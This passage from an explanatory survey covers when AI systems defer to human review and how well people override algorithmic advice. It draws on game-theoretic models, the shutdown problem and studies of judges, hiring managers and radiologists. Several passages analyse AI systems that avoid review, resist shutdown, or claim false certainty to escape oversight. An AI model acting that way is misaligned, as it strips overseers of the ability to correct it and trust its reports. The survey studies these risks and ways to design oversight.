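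How often a system requests review is therefore a poor measure of whether it shares the principal's aims. Even a system that does share them might prefer to tell her less, because giving her more information can lower the payoff for both of them if she ignores what its requests reveal.

Garber and colleagues argue that a system can be a concern even if, in a model, it avoids review only when this serves the principal. The payoffs in such a model may not capture everything she cares about, so a system that maximises them could avoid review when she would have wanted to stop it. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in real life.

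### Learning when to ask

In both models, asking for approval costs nothing. In the plant example, if reviewing the plan cost the principal more than 1.2 million in time and delay, even a system acting only in her interest would sign the contract without asking.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes this cost and lets the system learn from experience when to ask. At each step of a task, the system either acts alone or asks, and at the same time the human decides whether to trust it or oversee it. She can replace or stop its action only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee.

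Overman and Bayati give a condition under which more autonomy for the system cannot harm the human. It applies to a *Markov potential game*, in which both players share a quantity called the potential. If only one player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. The human's payoff is then the potential plus a term that depends only on what the system does. Overman and Bayati also assume that this second term does not fall when the system switches from asking to acting.

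If the system gains 2 by acting instead of asking, the potential also rises by 2. The second term in the human's payoff does not fall, so she gains at least 2. But if she valued being consulted for its own sake, that term might fall by 3, and she would lose 1.

Both conditions hold automatically if the two players receive the same reward. Overman and Bayati also describe a case with different rewards, in which she can only approve the action or shut the system down, and being asked lowers her reward. They assume that the action is worth at least as much to her as to the system. This assumption leaves little to prove, because any action that benefits the system must also benefit her. It also excludes cases like the opening example, where the consultant gains from building plants that lose her money.

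The researchers first tested the idea on a simulated grid. The system had learned an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers placed lava across it in three places. The overseer could recognise danger but did not know the way, so when it intervened it chose a safe move at random. Both shared a penalty of 50 for entering the lava and small penalties for asking and overseeing. After training, they avoided the lava and reached the goal, with the system asking and the overseer intervening at 28% of steps.

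The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email or online payments. In one, a user wants to let party guests in through a smart lock from 8 pm, but doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when access should end. If the assistant acts without review at either point, it has at least a 75% chance of incurring a penalty of 40. Asking and overseeing each incur a penalty of 3.

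In this scenario, the AI earns −32 on average if it never asks for review and −18 if it asks at every step. Overman and Bayati report 21 for asking only at the two risky points, but subtracting the penalties for asking and overseeing, which they leave out, lowers this to about 11.

In one experiment, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters were trained, one as the assistant and the other as the human overseer. On scenarios held out from training, the assistant asked for review at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Training changed their behaviour most at safe steps, where both rates had started at 40–50%. At risky steps, both had started at around 85%.

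These results show that two models can learn to coordinate when they share a reward. They are weaker evidence about whether people would oversee a system this well. No humans took part, the instructions told the assistant to ask about ambiguous tasks, and the descriptions of risky steps often mentioned what was missing. Review always prevented the harm in these scenarios, but a real overseer might approve the wrong guest list.

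### When the system has aims of its own

The case for waiting is weaker if the system does not share the principal's payoffs. Suppose that in the plant example the system also gains b million from any plant built, whatever the plant is worth to the principal. If she makes no mistakes, the system earns on average 2 + b million by signing and 0.8(4 + b) million by waiting. It still waits if b is below 6, because it too would rather not build the plants she would stop.

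The system may therefore still defer when it has a moderate conflict of interest, but the more often she makes mistakes, the smaller that conflict must be. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the system waits only if b is below about 2.9. The consultant, who gains from every plant and bears none of the losses, would never wait.

Overman and Bayati also allow for slightly different payoffs. If the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than δ, and the system gains more than 2δ by acting alone, the human must gain too. If each player's reward at each step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

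This second guarantee can be very weak. In a version of the grid experiment, the system received a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the human received a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing, and neither penalty counted against the other player. The players still avoided the lava, but with γ = 0.99 the formula allows the human to lose up to 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava.

The theory is discouraging for more general aims. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

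Another approach is to make deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a system that ranks obeying humans and preserving their access to the off switch above its task. Such a system would wait for them even if it were certain what they wanted. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by Christiano that training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could make a system stably willing to accept correction.

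*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a system that always defers is not necessarily useful, and that a useful system does not necessarily always defer. In the plant example, a principal who is wrong 30% of the time earns slightly less from a system that always waits than from one that always signs. She might still prefer the system that waits if she is unsure whether it shares her aims, because her review would protect her if it does not.

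She can also make acting alone less attractive. A system that gains an extra 10 million from any plant does 0.8 million better on average by signing than by waiting for a principal who makes no mistakes. If she detects 20% of unapproved contracts, a penalty worth more than 4 million to the system would make it wait, but she would have to find a penalty that affects its decisions. It may be simpler to tell the bank not to release any money without her signature. The system then has to submit the plan, and she still has to decide how much of it to check.

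## How well people override algorithmic advice

When an AI system submits its plan, the head of the company can approve it or override it. In the models so far, she weighs the system's advice correctly, but real people often don't. They may follow bad advice (*over-reliance*) or override good advice (*under-reliance*).

An override rate alone does not show whether someone overrides the right recommendations. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, a person who overrides 10% of its recommendations may be correcting all of its errors or rejecting only sound advice. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what would have happened under the other decision, and they rarely know this outside the laboratory. Most of the field evidence also concerns job tests and risk scores, which are far simpler than current AI systems.

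### Managers who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, a useful gain in a job where the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

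The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made with the test. A manager makes an exception each time he hires a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and his exception rate is the number of exceptions he makes divided by the most he could have made. Suppose he fills two jobs from a pool of two green applicants and two yellow ones, who are rated lower. If he hires one of each, he makes one exception, because he has put one yellow applicant ahead of one green one. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made four exceptions, because each would have been put ahead of two green ones. His exception rate is therefore 1/4. The average rate was 22%.

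Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed about 6% less time, compared with managers at the same location with similar applicants. In the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers either. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired there in a later month, and they stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, but this estimate is imprecise.

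The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow one, he appears to have made an exception. The result still holds in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such false exceptions are less likely.

The study measures only the average result of overriding good advice, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent. It cannot measure how often managers followed bad advice, because when a green applicant left after a week, nobody knows whether a yellow one would have stayed.

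### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. It recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

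A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if the two are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could see what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from the differences between judges, whom the court assigned to cases almost at random. Suppose some judges release 80% of defendants below a certain score, and 14% of those released go on to misbehave. Other judges release 90%, and 15% of those released misbehave. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone below that score gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group.

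On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of facts that weren't in the score. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts used in the original score. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that the additional facts they used were informative. The other judges did worse than their own imitation, so the additional facts seem to have made their decisions worse.

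In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

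A court would have difficulty letting only the best judges override the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, and the better judges resemble the others in experience and political affiliation. The one notable difference is that far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

The comparison measures the harm from bad overrides minus the benefit from good ones. A judge who follows a bad recommendation makes the same mistake as the algorithm, so the comparison does not show how often judges followed bad advice.

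Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and coauthors, who found that most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite Finkelstein and coauthors, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

### Radiologists who see an AI prediction

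An experiment can separate the two errors more easily, because researchers can compare the same person's decisions with and without advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

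The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved performance when the system was very confident and worsened it when the system was uncertain. They also improved the performance of radiologists who were unsure and worsened that of radiologists who were confident.

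Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose illness and health are equally likely before the X-ray, and a radiologist sees a shadow on it and puts the chance of illness at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The system also reports 80%. If its evidence were independent of hers, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If it relied only on the same shadow, the chance would still be 80%.

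Now suppose it did rely on the same shadow, but she treats its report as independent and gives it half the weight an independent report deserves. She multiplies her odds by 2 instead of 4 and arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 85%, she treats a patient she would rightly have left untreated without the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues show that radiologists would still benefit from the predictions if underweighting them were the only mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on the same failure to allow for shared evidence.

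Given these mistakes, most patients would be best served by a radiologist or the AI system working alone. Similarly, Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises Vaccaro and coauthors' 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, and concludes that people and AI may handle decisions better separately and creative tasks better together. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) adds that the result also depends on whether the person or the system is better at the task. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work according to who was better at each part. Comparing overall performance also can't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little.

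### Which cases to give to a person

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for dividing decisions between a person and an AI system. Suppose the system reports a probability x that a statement is true, and its reports are *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely are true. If the system decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the report is right. The system should decide when its own chance of being right is greater than V(x), and the person should decide otherwise.

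The researchers estimated V by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each from a database drawn from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The advice came from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, which had no web access. The table shows the estimates for three levels of advice.

| Reported chance that the statement is true | Accuracy if people always followed the report | Accuracy when people decided after seeing it |
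|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the system when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. When it reported 81% confidence, people overrode good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, by 2 statements in every 100. The researchers knew the correct answer to every statement, so the experiment can measure both errors, but V shows only the balance between them.

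The best design therefore lets the system decide when its report is below 33% or above 69%, and gives people the remaining statements along with the report.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the system's report | 67.3% |
| People, after seeing a report with only three levels | 73.2% |
| The system | 73.3% |
| People, after seeing the exact report | 73.5% |
| The system when confident, otherwise people without the report | 74.8% |
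| The system when confident, otherwise people with the report | 75.1% |

Dividing the statements between people and the system accounts for nearly all the improvement over leaving every decision to the system. Showing people the report on the uncertain statements adds only 0.3 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five of these policies on new participants and got results within 1.6 points of their predictions.

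The participants gave the system's reports about the right weight but were too confident in their own information. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight.

Advice can also make people less careful. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system reported certainty than when it reported 50%. A designer might therefore want to withhold some information. Suppose the system puts half of the statements at 40% and the other half at 60%. The designer can have it report these exact figures or report 50% for every statement. If people are right 64% of the time with the exact figures and 62% of the time with 50%, the system should report the exact figures. If the exact figures made people so careless that they were right only 60% of the time, it should report 50%. In this experiment,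 the loss of effort was too small to justify withholding information. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Dell'Acqua in which people did better with a less precise AI system because they worked harder.

The method also predicts what would happen if a better system, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still let people decide a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and its estimated accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the model decided everything. This forecast assumes that people would respond to the newer model's reports as they did to GPT-4o's and would know as much about the statements that are difficult for it.

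The design gives the system full control over the cases where it reports the most confidence. That makes sense if its reports are calibrated. A misaligned system could avoid review by claiming to be certain, which is why the trust region discounts extreme reports. Testing calibration on past cases would help only if the system reported the same way once it was making the decisions.

### Explanations that people can check

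Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it lets them verify the answer. The completed Sudoku grid in the earlier example meets this standard, but a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction does not. Someone can understand the whole list and still not know whether the prediction is right.

Lumbroso cites several experiments that support this view. Bansal and coauthors (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and coauthors (2025) likewise found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice helped people tell the two apart. Because these experiments compare reliance on correct and incorrect advice, they can measure both the error of accepting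 wrong advice and the error of rejecting correct advice.

A study by Chen and coauthors (2023) suggests that requiring full verification may be too strict. In their experiment, showing people influential factors did not help, but showing them examples that supported their own reasoning did. An example does not prove a prediction right, but it may give the reader a reason to doubt a wrong one. An explanation may be useful as a check even if it is only slightly less convincing for bad advice than for good. If it is equally convincing for both, its detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate, so it is useless.

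People also have to use the checks available to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, participants were paid for accuracy but reported using an outside source for only 64% of statements.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent may ask for approval many times during one task, and each request may depend on steps that the user has not followed. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite a study of experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

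This evidence concerns over-reliance. It does not show how often tired users also reject sound actions, or how many harmful actions they let through.

### Helping people to override better

One common proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Deciding first might reduce over-reliance, but it could also make people defend a wrong first answer.

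Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer follows 95% of its good advice and 80% of its bad advice. She is then right 87.5% of the time. Now suppose that when she makes her own decision before seeing the advice, she follows 90% of the good advice and 50% of the bad. Her accuracy falls to 86%. Deciding first may still be worthwhile if following bad advice is much more harmful than overriding good advice. If it is ten times as harmful, deciding first reduces the total harm by about 30%.

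The radiology experiment provides some indirect evidence. In one version, radiologists assessed each patient without the AI system's prediction, and then again with it. The researchers found no sign that the order of the assessments affected diagnostic quality. However, they were not testing an unaided first assessment as a remedy, and it requires assessing every case twice.

A firm could also limit how often people override the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues cite Frankel's theoretical work on when a firm should cap its managers' exceptions. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and prevent some from using valuable information. Giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out might help them make better exceptions without a cap. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to consider the facts that the better judges use, such as a defendant's ability to pay bail.

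Getting people to follow advice more often may achieve little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. How a system presents its advice can also affect how people respond. Judges in Kentucky already received risk predictions when the state added explicit recommendations in 2011. Albright found that the recommendations had an effect of their own, and McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that bail decisions changed even when the predictions did not. A change in how often judges agree with an algorithm does not by itself show whether they are making fewer mistakes of either kind.

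For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing deliberately at important steps, rotating reviewers, and training reviewers to recognise fatigue. These measures sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents attractive. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend preserving reviewers' skills, because people who seldom do a task themselves become worse at spotting mistakes in it. This is a problem for any design that automates the cases where the system is confident. The people in the fact-checking experiment had practised on both easy and difficult statements. If they saw only difficult ones for years, they might no longer judge them well enough to justify dividing the work this way.
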